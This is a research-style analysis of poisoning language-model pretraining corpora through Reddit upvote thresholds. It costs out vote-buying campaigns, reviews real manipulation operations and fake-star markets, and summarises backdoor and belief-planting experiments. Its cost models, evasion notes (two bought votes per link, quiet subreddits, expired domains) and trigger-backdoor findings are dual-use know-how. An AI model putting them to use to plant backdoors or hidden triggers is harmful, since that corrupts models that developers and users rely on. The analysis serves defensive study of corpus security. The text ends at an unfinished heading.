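L is the number of links, v the number of votes each link needs, c the price of a vote, and r the share of votes that are not removed. A is the number of accounts that post the links, a the price of each account, and w the labour cost per link. The example below uses 250 links because 250 planted documents were enough to give test models a hidden trigger in one set of experiments.

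The first term is the cost of votes. Each row assumes that no real reader votes.

| Case | Price of a vote | Share that stick | Votes bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised price, no losses | $0.02 | 100% | 500 | $10 |
| Advertised price, half lost | $0.02 | 50% | 1,000 | $20 |
| Héder's price with fee, no losses | $0.078 | 100% | 500 | $39 |
| Héder's price with fee, losses as on X | $0.078 | 43% | 1,152 | $89 |
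| Ten times the advertised price, half lost | $0.20 | 50% | 1,000 | $200 |

Dividing by r gives the right number of surviving votes on average, but a link fails if fewer than two of its votes survive. If a manipulator buys four votes for each link and each vote has an even chance of surviving, the chance that at least two survive is 11 in 16, so only about 172 of the 250 links pass. Getting 250 through takes about 364 links and 1,455 votes, which raises the cost in the last row from $200 to $291. If Reddit instead cancels either all of a link's votes or none, buying two votes for each of 500 links gets about 250 through for $200, but the manipulator has to post twice as many links.

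Posting the links costs more than buying the votes at the advertised price. Héder recorded 116,682 tasks for writing or publishing a post, mostly on Twitter and Google+, at an average of 23 cents, or 25 cents with the fee. At that rate, posting 250 links costs $63. With 25 new accounts at nine cents each and $10 for votes, the total is about $75.

A manipulator who pays $15 for each post from an established account spends $3,750 on posting, or about $3,950 in total with the most expensive votes in the table. Votes make up 13 per cent of the cost of the cheap campaign and 5 per cent of the cost of the expensive one. Neither total includes writing and hosting the 250 pages, which honest website owners also pay for.

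Some of these inputs are much firmer than others:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Two votes per ignored link | Exact, from Reddit's scoring rule |
| $0.078 a vote | Measured on one website in 2016 and 2017 |
| $0.02 a vote, $0.093 an account, $15 a post | Advertised in 2026 |
| $0.20 a vote | Assumed, as a deliberately high price |
| 43% of votes stick | Measured on X, assumed for Reddit |
| 50% of votes stick | Assumed |
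| $0.25 to post a link | Measured on other sites, assumed for Reddit |
| 25 accounts for 250 links | Assumed |

The votes would be unaffordable only if the uncertain inputs were wrong by a very large factor. If a vote cost a dollar and only one in ten lasted, 250 links would need 5,000 votes and cost $5,000, a modest sum for a company or a government. A corpus builder directly controls only one input, the number of votes needed, and can raise it by setting a higher threshold.

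### Passing without buying votes

A manipulator may not need to buy votes. Glenski and Weninger describe "vote nudging", where someone asks a few friends to upvote a new post and then lets it gain votes on its own. They consider it the easiest and most common kind of vote manipulation, and note that a post with three or four upvotes can withstand a stray downvote. Two friends are enough to reach a threshold of 3. If each vote takes ten seconds, each friend can vote on 250 links in about 42 minutes.

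Someone who owns the voting accounts can use each one to vote on any number of posts, so two new accounts costing 19 cents could in principle supply all 500 votes. This is the crudest pattern, because the same two voters appear on every link. Glenski and Weninger note that a site can easily spot several votes from one internet address.

Brigading is unnecessary at this scale. To promote 250 links, each member of a group of 50 would have to cast only ten votes, but the organiser would have to recruit the members, keep them interested and trust them all to stay quiet. That effort makes sense for swaying a large public argument. Unorganised groups matter more to a low threshold. Members of a subreddit devoted to a cause will upvote pages that support it because they agree with them, and those votes are genuine.

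Many links also pass the threshold with no special effort, and a better title raises the odds. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018), a survey of academic research on the site, describes a test in which submissions with a "good" title had about three times the score of those with a "bad" one after a day. Reposting a link can also replace fake votes, since many popular links failed on their first submission. Under EleutherAI's summed rule, reposting can work without any votes.

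Under a per-post rule, reposting is slower than buying votes and probably more expensive. If 40 per cent of submissions reach 3 upvotes unaided and each attempt is independent, a link needs two and a half submissions on average. For 250 links, that means 375 extra posts, which would cost about $95 at 25 cents each, while bought votes would cost $10 at the advertised price. Attempts are not truly independent, because a page that readers dislike will tend to fail every time. Reposting therefore works best for pages with some real appeal, and a manipulator who can write those has little need to buy votes.

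## How much vote manipulation is caught, and what have real campaigns achieved?

Reddit says it cancels about 2 million fake votes a day, but it does not say how many it misses. Most known campaigns drew little attention. Of the 944 accounts Reddit linked to a Russian propaganda operation in 2018, 662 had no karma. However, their operators wanted large audiences, while passing a corpus threshold takes only two votes.

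### What Reddit counts

In June 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company's systems revoke 2 million inauthentic votes and block 23 million views of spam every day, PPC Land reports. Reddit's July announcement put the number of revoked votes at close to 2 million, according to Chen (2026) in *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*, and Social Media Today specifies that these are votes on posts. According to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*, Reddit also caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, and users saw 20 per cent less spam than a year earlier.

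A count of caught votes does not reveal how many fake votes survive. If Reddit catches a share k of all fake votes and revokes R of them a day, the number it misses is

M = R × (1 − k) / k

Reddit does not publish k, and the answer depends almost entirely on it.

| Assumed share caught | Fake votes missed per day | Ignored links those votes could lift to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 20,000 | About 10,000 |
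| 90% | About 222,000 | About 111,000 |
| 50% | 2 million | 1 million |

The last column is an upper limit, because most buyers want visibility and put many votes on one post. Still, a system that caught 99 per cent of manipulated votes would miss enough every day for 40 campaigns of 250 links. Each campaign needs 500 surviving votes, or 0.025 per cent of the number Reddit says it revokes daily.

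Changes in the count are also hard to interpret. Reddit told reporters that it was catching more spam because its tools had improved, not because spam had grown much. That may be true, but an increase in spam would also raise the count.

Reddit also doesn't disclose how quickly it revokes votes. The delay matters because a fake vote still counts toward the threshold if Reddit cancels it after the score snapshot. PPC Land notes that Huffman's post did not describe the vote system in any detail.

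Reddit measures its success partly by how much spam people see, which makes sense for protecting readers. If the 23 million blocked views and the 25,000 caught posts cover the same material, each caught post would otherwise have had an average of about 920 views. A link in a quiet subreddit with two bought votes may get fewer than ten views. Missing thousands of these links would hardly change Reddit's exposure figure, so the company has little reason to look for them.

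### Who has to prove they are human

In March 2026 Huffman announced that accounts using automation in permitted ways would carry an "App" label, and that Reddit would ask some other accounts to show that a person was behind them. PPC Land (2026) describes these checks as selective, and the Daily Perspective's *Reddit's Bot Crisis Forces Reckoning on Anonymity* (2026) says that only suspicious accounts face them and can respond with Face ID, a passkey or other methods. Huffman said Reddit wanted to know that a user was human, not who the user was. The same article says Reddit removes roughly 100,000 accounts a day.

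In November 2026, Reddit was still checking only accounts it already suspected, according to Novaknown. An account that casts a few votes a month and never posts gives the company little reason to suspect it.

A human check would also miss much of the market for upvotes, even if every user had to pass it. The people Héder saw earning a few cents per upvote were real, and so are friends who upvote as a favour. A passkey or face scan can confirm that a person is present, but not that they read the link or voted for it freely. The check should work better against Sybil accounts, since one operator with 500 accounts would have to pass it 500 times.

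Reddit said that volunteer community moderators made more than 52 per cent of post and comment removals between July and December 2025, The Star reports. Moderators judge content and cannot see who voted, so their removals do little to uncover bought votes on a page that looks acceptable.

### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a Russian company in St Petersburg that employed people to pose as ordinary users of foreign social networks. Reddit announced in April 2018 that it had found 944 accounts it suspected of belonging to the agency. This is the most useful case for judging an upvote threshold because Reddit left the accounts visible for others to study, and they were active from 2015 to early 2018, while Reddit users were posting many of the links that went into WebText.

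| Karma of the account | Number of accounts |
|---|---|
| Negative | 8 |
| Zero | 662 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 261 |
| Over 10,000 | 13 |

The counts come from *#TrollTracker* (2018), a summary of Reddit's list by the disinformation research group DFRLab. Gizmodo reports that Reddit had banned 145 of the 282 accounts with nonzero karma before its investigation began. Reddit's ordinary defences had therefore caught about half of the accounts that had drawn any votes.

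The other half includes some long-lived accounts. One, shomyo, was created in 2010, collected 48,619 karma and stayed open until Reddit published the list. The most successful, rubinjer, reached 99,493 karma by posing as an American supporter of Donald Trump and posting pictures that mocked Hillary Clinton. DFRLab thinks it did well because it imitated real activists convincingly. If so, its votes came from real people who liked its posts, so no system for detecting fake votes would have cancelled them.

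BuzzFeed News' *Russian Trolls Used Reddit To Post Cat Pictures, Racist Jokes* found that 71 of the accounts had more than 1,000 karma. Among the 25 most popular accounts, the posts that spread furthest were pictures of cute animals, mostly cats and dogs, rather than propaganda. The cat pictures may have served to build karma.

The list probably contains mistakes. Global Voices (2018) reported complaints from ordinary users that Reddit had wrongly included them. Reddit has not explained how it identified the accounts, so outsiders cannot estimate the error rate.

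### Were the silent accounts voting?

DFRLab took the 662 accounts with zero karma to be largely inactive. For *Who Let The Trolls Out?*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) searched Pushshift's archive and the accounts' own pages, and found that only 335 of the 944 had ever posted a submission or comment. They suspect instead that the other 609 existed to vote some posts up and others down.

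An account earns karma from the votes it receives, not the votes it casts, so an account with zero karma could be either a dedicated voting account or an abandoned one. Three quarters of the accounts appeared in a single burst in the first half of 2015, which suggests bulk creation, but an operator may make accounts in bulk and never use them. Only Reddit has the voting records that could show whether these accounts voted.

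If Zannettou and colleagues are right, the accounts that look like the campaign's failures would matter most for a corpus. If each of the 609 had cast just ten votes in three years, they would have cast 6,090 in total. At two votes each, that is enough to lift 3,045 ignored links to a score of 3, and no account would have voted often enough to stand out.

### Where the agency's links led

The agency did post links to its own pages. Zannettou and colleagues counted the websites linked in the 335 accounts' posts, and 27.6 per cent of the links went to the picture host Imgur. BlackMattersUS.com and DoNotShoot.us, two propaganda sites tied to the agency, accounted for 8.3 and 3.6 per cent. Most of the other common destinations were ordinary news outlets such as The New York Times, CNN and Fox News.

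Some of the links to the agency's sites scored far more than 3, and WIRED found that some had received hundreds of upvotes. Accounts had posted the links in 2016, at times 25 in an hour. Reddit had already deactivated several of the accounts that posted most of them, and it deactivated two more after WIRED asked about them, but the posts were still on the site.

Banning an account did not remove its links or their scores, so a corpus builder using Reddit's bulk records in 2018 would still have found the agency's links. Those with at least 3 points would have met WebText's vote rule, although some of the pages may have failed a later step.

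These studies report where the agency's links led but not the score of each one, so they don't show how many of its pages cleared the threshold. Anyone with a copy of OpenWebText2 could find out by looking up the scores saved for the two sites' pages.

Blocking known propaganda sites would help only for a time. *On Reddit, Russian propagandists try new tricks* (Collins, 2018) describes how, in September 2018, Reddit users traced links in a pro-Trump community to a website that shared infrastructure with the agency. The links pointed to a different address, GEOTUS.army, which redirected readers to the propaganda site. DivestTrump, the user who had reported the first batch of posts, kept looking, and Engadget (2019) then reported at least three more websites targeting conservative subreddits in similar ways. In both cases, people outside Reddit noticed the pattern and made it public.

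### Accounts that Reddit had not listed

Reddit's list of 944 accounts was probably incomplete. *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (Saeed, Ali and colleagues, 2021) looked for more accounts run by the same people, starting with the 335 on the list that had posted something. These accounts tended to comment on one another's submissions. They also often posted articles under identical titles, because Reddit fills in the title of a linked page by default.

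Saeed and colleagues first collected every account that had commented on a known troll's submission or posted a submission with the same title, which gave them 53,763 candidates. They then trained a classifier on nine features, such as how often an account replied to known trolls and how many comments it had written. The classifier flagged 1,248 of the candidates as likely trolls.

By April 2021, Reddit had suspended or the owners had deleted only 298 of those 1,248 accounts. The other 950 were still open three years after the agency was exposed.

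The evidence that all 1,248 suspected accounts were trolls is mixed. Saeed and colleagues report that 66 per cent showed at least one of four suspicious signs. But one sign was having posted any of ten common words, including "people", "money" and "news", and another was having deleted at least one comment or submission, which many honest users do. The timing evidence is stronger. The suspected accounts' submissions rose and fell with those of the known trolls (a correlation of 0.5), while the other candidates' submissions hardly did (0.07).

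However, the classifier may have missed many troll accounts. Two researchers read the posts of 20 accounts that it had cleared, and at least one of them thought that 2 of the 20 behaved like trolls. Saeed and colleagues call this a false negative rate of 10 per cent, but 10 per cent of the roughly 52,500 cleared accounts is about 5,250, over four times as many as the classifier found. The true number is probably much lower, because a sample of 20 is tiny and rude posts don't prove that someone works for a troll farm. Even so, we can't say that the method finds nearly all troll accounts.

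The detector also cannot find accounts that only vote, because all its features depend on posts and comments. Saeed and colleagues point out that Reddit knows who voted for what and could use that information to build a much better detector.

The 1,248 accounts had written 26,984 comments, which averaged 5.7 points, compared with 4.8 for comments by the other candidates. Both averages are above the minimum of 3 that Soldaini and colleagues set for Dolma. A few very popular comments can raise an average a great deal, so these figures do not show what share of comments passed, but the suspected trolls evidently had no special difficulty getting votes.

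### Secondary Infektion

Secondary Infektion, another Russian operation, planted forged documents and false stories on many sites. In December 2019, shortly before a British general election, Reddit connected the operation to posts on its site that shared leaked papers on trade talks between Britain and the United States. Reddit banned 61 accounts and one subreddit, and said that some of the accounts had manipulated votes on the original post.

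According to Reddit's announcement, 42 of the accounts had zero karma or less, 13 had between 1 and 9, and the highest of the remaining six had 48. Apart from the trade papers, their posts drew little attention, and moderators or Reddit's usual systems had removed many of them.

The operators avoided reusing accounts, which made them hard to trace but also kept them from building a reputation. This was a bad tradeoff for gaining influence, but it would be almost no handicap in passing an upvote threshold, where the voter's reputation makes no difference.

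### AI accounts on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a campaign on r/changemyview without using fake votes. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Over several months, the researchers posted 1,783 AI-written comments without telling users, sometimes in the voice of an invented person such as a trauma counsellor. The comments earned 137 deltas, about one for every 13. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and users were angry that nobody had asked for their consent.

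The experiment suggests that honest votes may not be enough to filter out fake comments. The commenters were fake, but the readers who rewarded them were real, so a vote-checking system would have had nothing to revoke. A delta is also much harder to earn than an upvote, because the reader has to admit publicly to having changed their mind. Deltas do not count towards a comment's score, though, so they don't show how many of the comments would have met Dolma's minimum.

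Cheap language models let anyone use this method. A manipulator who can generate comments that a subreddit likes may not need to buy votes.

### Groups of real people

Organised voting predates Reddit's prominence. Digg, a rival once larger than Reddit, let users vote stories up or "bury" them. In 2010 the news site AlterNet published an investigation of the Digg Patriots, a group of about a hundred conservative users who coordinated over a mailing list to bury stories they considered liberal. Each member was a real person with one vote, and together they removed pages from view.

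Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied brigading between subreddits across about 36,000 communities over 40 months. They looked for cases in which a post in one subreddit linked with hostile intent to a discussion in another, and members of the first then went there to comment. Under 1 per cent of communities started 74 per cent of these conflicts.

That concentration helps a corpus builder, who could give less weight to votes on submissions that a known hostile subreddit had linked to. But Kumar and colleagues had to measure brigades by the comments they left, so their data would miss a group that votes without commenting, or one that organises outside Reddit, as the Digg Patriots did.

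### Running the subreddit

Some campaigns have avoided hostile voters and moderators by posting in communities they control. The IRA's account shomyo created the subreddit r/uncen, which received 11 per cent of all the agency's posts. Zannettou and colleagues judged that it was mainly used to spread news articles of doubtful credibility. BuzzFeed News describes the subreddit as little known, so it probably did little to persuade the public, but a quiet subreddit is enough for someone trying to get text into a training corpus.

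Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM helps brands appear in chatbots' answers, told Bloomberg that some customers in niche industries had benefited from creating and moderating new subreddits, according to The Star's copy of the article.

Taking over an existing subreddit would be more valuable, because it already has readers. CEPA, a think tank, argues in a commentary that people with an anti-Ukrainian agenda have taken control of moderation in several subreddits. One example is r/ABoringDystopia, which had 781,000 members, where moderators left false claims about Ukraine up on a post with 1,300 upvotes. CEPA's evidence is mostly the pattern of what moderators removed and kept, and moderators who sincerely held those views might have made the same choices.

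### Marketing aimed at chatbots

The newest campaigns are commercial. They use "generative engine optimisation", which means creating web content so that chatbots will mention a brand. Reddit is a natural target because OpenAI and Google have deals to use its discussions, which their chatbots often cite.

The clearest case is r/biohackers, a large subreddit about supplements and do-it-yourself biology. In spring 2026, its moderators announced restrictions on posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They had discovered that companies selling these products were systematically planting content in the community, according to Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026), which cites 404 Media. The restrictions applied to everyone, which suggests that the moderators could not reliably tell planted posts from sincere ones.

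These companies mainly target live search. When someone asks a chatbot for advice, it may look up current web pages and use them in its reply, so a planted post can have an effect as soon as the search finds it. Ahmed said that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day. Text planted for pretraining may have no effect for months or years, until a new model is trained on it.

Once Reddit deletes a post, a live search should soon stop finding it. Reddit had taken down some of Ahmed's cited posts, and she kept publishing new ones in response. Text planted for a training corpus, however, has to last only until the day of collection.

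Marketing posts can still reach a training corpus by accident. A company that collects recent Reddit discussions for pretraining will also collect the planted recommendations, and a minimum score will not exclude the ones that marketers' votes have pushed above it.

### The market for GitHub stars

Outsiders can study fake engagement better on GitHub than on Reddit, because GitHub shows who starred a project and when. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) used this data to search for suspected fakes among 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024.

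The StarScout program looks for two patterns. The first is throwaway accounts, which star a single project, take at most one other action there that day, and then show no further activity. The second is "lockstep" behaviour, in which the same accounts repeatedly star the same projects at about the same time. To find it, the program searched for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which every project had received stars from at least half the accounts within 30 days. Sellers find lockstep behaviour hard to avoid because they have to serve many customers by set dates with a limited number of accounts.

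The program flagged 6.0 million stars as suspected fakes. He et al. then kept only projects that received more than 50 of these in one month, and where they made up over half of that month's stars and over a tenth of the project's total. This left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts. In July 2024, the worst month, 16.7 per cent of projects that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected fake star campaign.

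The researchers tested the program on a known malware network that had promoted itself with stars. It found 81 per cent of the network's projects and 76 per cent of its accounts. They also checked how many of the suspected projects and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025.

| Share deleted by January 2025 | Suspected campaigns | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 90.4% | 5.0% |
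| Accounts | 57.1% | 3.5% |

The high deletion rates suggest that the suspicions were mostly right, but they also reflect the kinds of projects GitHub polices. Most of the deleted projects had names typical of pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that many were malware in disguise. GitHub had a strong reason to remove these whether or not anyone had bought stars for them. About 129,000 suspected accounts were still open and could star other projects.

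Only 78 of the 18,617 projects with bought stars appeared on GitHub's Trending page in the records that He and colleagues checked, although those records covered just five programming languages. They also found that fake stars attracted some extra attention for less than two months and hurt a project's popularity later.

The study by He and colleagues would have missed a campaign against a low threshold. StarScout excludes any project with fewer than 50 suspected fake stars, since sellers often require a minimum order of 50. Five fake stars on each of a thousand projects would have met the BigCode team's five-star minimum every time without being counted in the study.

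### What two votes look like to a detector

Reddit could set its own detector lower than 50, but smaller numbers provide less evidence. If a manipulator used a random pair of 100 accounts to lift each of 250 links, each account would vote five times on average. There are 4,950 possible pairs of accounts and 31,125 pairs of links, so only about six pairs of links (31,125 / 4,950) would share the same two accounts. Among the millions of real users who share an interest, many pairs vote together more often than the manipulator's accounts would.

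Other patterns could still expose the manipulator, such as all 100 accounts using one internet connection or voting only for posts by the same few submitters. A professional seller who reuses accounts for many customers would be easier to catch than a careful individual with a small task.

The known campaigns were attempting something much harder than passing an upvote filter. DFRLab calls the impact of one IRA account, SouthLoneStar, minimal because its only comment reached two points. That was one vote short of Dolma's minimum. Another account, DorothieBell, collected 89 points in total, mostly with posts of cats, jokes and recipes. That is negligible for a political campaign, but the same number of votes could raise 44 ignored links to a threshold of 3.

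These are only the cases that came to light, usually because the campaign was conspicuous. Reddit users recognised propaganda websites, moderators noticed a flood of posts about peptides, and the Zurich researchers came forward themselves. Someone who posted 250 dull, plausible pages in quiet subreddits and gave each two votes would leave none of these clues, so the lack of any known campaign against a training corpus is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

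## Does a link that passes the threshold reach and change a model?

A score of 3 only puts a link on a download list. The page still has to download successfully and pass cleaning, and its text then has to affect the model while mixed with millions or billions of other documents. Researchers have estimated the odds of inclusion for comments planted on web pages, but not for links that people vote on. Tests of planted text show that a few hundred documents can teach a model to react to a secret phrase, but changing its opinions or character seems to take far more.

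### HalfLife and planted comments

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment that an outsider plants on a web page would end up in a pretraining corpus. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

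A page is injectable if outsiders can put text on it, such as a comment. The comment is captured if it appears in the plain text that a program extracts from the page. The page must then pass the corpus's cleaning rules.

The researchers searched 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl copy for comment sections. They replaced the comments in the saved pages with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the altered pages through the filters for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Ai2's Olmo 3 models. They posted nothing on live websites.

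| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language checks | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All steps together | About 0.13% |

The rules, language checks and classifier together let through 5.5 per cent of pages, so the formula gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055. Pages with their original comments passed these filters slightly more often, at 7.2 per cent, which suggests the results depend mostly on the rest of the page.

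The 0.13 per cent applies to a page picked at random from the crawl. Most such pages have no comment section, which attackers can see before they post. A posted comment has a 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 per cent, chance of inclusion. To get 250 comments into the corpus, attackers would have to check roughly 190,000 random pages but post on only about 6,300 of them.

The true odds could be much lower. A page with old comments may not accept new ones from strangers, and Graf and colleagues note that sites may block bots in ways that aren't visible in a saved page. They also tested only one set of filters, and the leading companies' crawlers may work differently.

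When the researchers applied the method to automated web advertisements, none of the advertisers' text appeared in the extracted pages, which ruled out that route.

### The chain for a voted link

A similar formula works for a page that enters a corpus through Reddit votes:

P(include) = P(stands) × P(score ≥ 3 | stands) × P(fetched | score ≥ 3) × P(kept | fetched)

A link must pass several steps in order. Its post must still be in the records when the builder collects them, and its recorded score must be at least 3. The download must then succeed, and the text must pass checks on length, language, duplication and, in some corpora, quality.

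Nobody has measured any of these four probabilities for planted links. There is especially little evidence on whether posts stay up, and the effect of a removal depends on who builds the dataset. Dolma's builders dropped posts that moderators had removed, whereas OpenWebText2's procedure had no such check. The closest evidence on whether a score lasts is the test on X, where 43 per cent of bought activity was still online after four weeks.

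EleutherAI's download program skips addresses that obviously lead to something other than text, and by default gives up on a page after 30 seconds. It saves a count of successful downloads for each batch of addresses, so anyone who repeated the process could easily work out the success rate.

In WebText, about 18 per cent of the links that met the threshold were fetched and kept as documents. The chance should be much higher for an ordinary article, because many of the lost links led to pictures and videos.

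The table combines these scraps of evidence with guesses to give a cautious case and a favourable one for the person planting the links.

| Step | Cautious | Favourable | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post stands | 50% | 95% | Assumed |
| The recorded score is at least 3 | 50% | 90% | Assumed |
| The page is fetched and its text kept | 18% | 90% | WebText's rate for all links; assumed |
| Whole chain | 4.5% | 77% | |
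| Links needed for 250 documents | About 5,600 | About 325 | |

The range is wide because the inputs are uncertain. In the cautious case, if every cost grew with the number of links, the cheap campaign in the cost model would cost about $1,700 instead of about $75.

### Pages that change after the vote

Reddit users vote on a title and a link, and the linked page can change before a dataset's builders download it, sometimes years later. OpenWebText's newest links were at least a year old at download, and OpenWebText2's oldest were about fifteen years old.

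*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls an attack on this gap "split-view poisoning", because the people who approve an item and the people who later download it see different content. The paper mainly studies image datasets, which consist of web addresses with captions. A caption stays the same when the image at its address changes, much as a Reddit score stays the same when the linked page changes.

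Such changes are common. One dataset from 2018 listed 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. The other 1.8 million had changed, often harmlessly, since a website may resize its pictures or save them in a new format. Web articles may change more or less often than images, and nobody has published a figure for pages linked from Reddit.

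An attacker can take over a page after people have voted on it if the website's domain name expires. This happens when the owner stops paying for the name, and anyone can then buy it and control every address under it. Carlini and colleagues found that controlling at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each dataset they priced would cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which has 408 million images, that is about 40,000 images.

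The same trick would work on a list of Reddit links. Whoever bought an expired domain would inherit the real votes that readers gave the former owner's page, so a system for detecting fake votes would not catch this. Older lists are more exposed. About 0.7 per cent of LAION-400M's images, listed in 2021, were on expired domains, compared with 6.5 per cent for a dataset from 2010. Carlini and colleagues checked two datasets for signs of this attack and found none.

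Some corpora, including OpenWebText, OpenWebText2 and the Pile, avoid much of this problem because their builders distribute the text itself. Every user trains on the same words, even if the websites have since changed. The text still dates from the day of the download rather than the day of the vote. People may want to rebuild OpenWebText2 from EleutherAI's instructions because the finished files are now hard to get, but they would download the pages as they are today.

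Dolma's Reddit comments have a much smaller gap because the text and the score come from the same record, although authors can edit a comment after people have voted on it.

### Corpora that a Reddit vote does not affect

The voted-link formula leaves out the probability that a developer will build a corpus from Reddit links, which may be the smallest in the chain. Most public corpora now start from Common Crawl. By Graf and colleagues' count, it supplies 97 per cent of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, another large public corpus.

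A link's Reddit score doesn't affect whether Common Crawl copies the page. A Reddit post might help a crawler discover a new site, but a post with a score of 1 should work as well as one with a score of 3. Votes affect corpora built from Common Crawl only through quality classifiers trained on upvoted threads, and a few fake votes hardly change those classifiers.

Planting comments is therefore the more worrying route for a corpus of this kind. If 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl's documents carried a planted comment, they would outnumber the Wikipedia portion of Dolma 3, which is 0.067 per cent of its documents. The first figure is a ceiling that would require planting comments on every suitable page, while the second describes text already in the corpus. The comparison still shows how many pages an outsider could write on.

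Votes can still matter for corpora that take comments or answers directly from voting sites, and for private corpora whose recipes nobody outside the company knows.

### What 250 documents did

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents it takes to create one. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, planting 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. They also varied the amount of clean data and used three random starting points for each setting, for a total of 72 models.

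Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken.

With 250 documents, every model size showed an increase of more than 200 by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The attack was no weaker at the lower share, which was less than a twentieth of the higher one. If this continues at larger sizes, a bigger corpus won't protect a model by diluting the documents. The leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and nobody has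 published a test on models that large.

Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, so their figure of 250 is a count of documents after filtering. Pages that are half gibberish might be filtered out. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, thought that a filter for improbable text might catch them, depending on where they appeared. They would probably be more likely to get into a WebText-style corpus, which has no quality classifier.

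Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stage that turns a model into a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues had tested this for a similar gibberish attack on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the backdoor survived when planted text made up 0.001 per cent of a 100-billion-token corpus. That is a million tokens, over twice the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

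More complicated behaviour needs more planted text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tried to make an AI agent take a harmful action when it met a trigger. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor survived post-training when planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times Souly and colleagues' number, the backdoor worked on only 1.4 per cent of test prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. The 2,500-document result comes from a single training run.

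### Why a belief is harder to plant

The number of documents may matter more than their share because a secret trigger has no competition. No ordinary web page contains the phrase, so everything the model learns about what follows it comes from the attacker. Beliefs about well-known subjects are different. Suppose n planted documents and m ordinary ones discuss the same question. In a crude model where each document counts equally, the attacker's influence is

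n / (n + m)

For a secret trigger, m is zero and the fraction is 1 however large the corpus is, provided n is large enough for the model to learn the pattern. For a question that 100,000 ordinary pages already discuss, 250 planted pages have an influence of about 0.25 per cent. A corpus ten times as large would have about ten times as many ordinary pages on the question, so the attacker would need ten times as many planted pages to have the same influence.

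The experiments on beliefs fit this account only partly. Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on text favouring one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the brands swapped. A model trained without planted text should score around 50 per cent. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the largest model's score, before and after instruction tuning.

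| Planted share of training tokens | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, even the smallest dose had a clear effect. The absolute amount of planted text also seems to matter here, as it does for triggers. The 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000 planted tokens, 0.001 per cent of its total, and shifted by 11.1 points. The 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000, 0.01 per cent of its total, and shifted by 9.5. The shifts may be similar despite the tenfold difference in planted share because few web pages compare the two brands in the same question-and-answer style as the planted text and the test, which would make m small.

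Most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of its shift at the highest dose, while the two largest kept under 15 per cent. The remaining 3.3 points in the table are smaller than the spread among models with no planted text, which scored from 51.3 to 56.5 per cent after tuning. When the planted passages had no question or answer labels, which makes them harder to filter out, the largest model showed no remaining effect.

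Zhang and colleagues got a more lasting result. They planted dialogues containing false facts or product preferences, such as the claim that HP printers are better than Epson's, and the models still favoured the planted answers after two rounds of post-training. But the planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, or 100 million tokens, and they tested smaller shares only for the gibberish attack. In a third experiment, they tried to make models obey harmful requests after a trigger, but the effect did not last through safety training.

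In a corpus the size of DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens, a share of 0.01 per cent would be 380 million tokens, or 380,000 pages of 1,000 tokens each. The pages would also have to differ from one another, because corpus builders delete near-copies. Graf and colleagues used only 40 planted passages for each brand pair, so at this share their largest model must have been trained on each passage well over a thousand times. A campaign of a few hundred upvoted links can't reproduce those conditions, except perhaps on a subject that hardly anyone else has written about.

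Planted beliefs can survive rewriting better than triggers. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, and in Graf and colleagues' tests about two-thirds of the planted claims survived this, while gibberish did not.

### Does text about AI shape how a model behaves?

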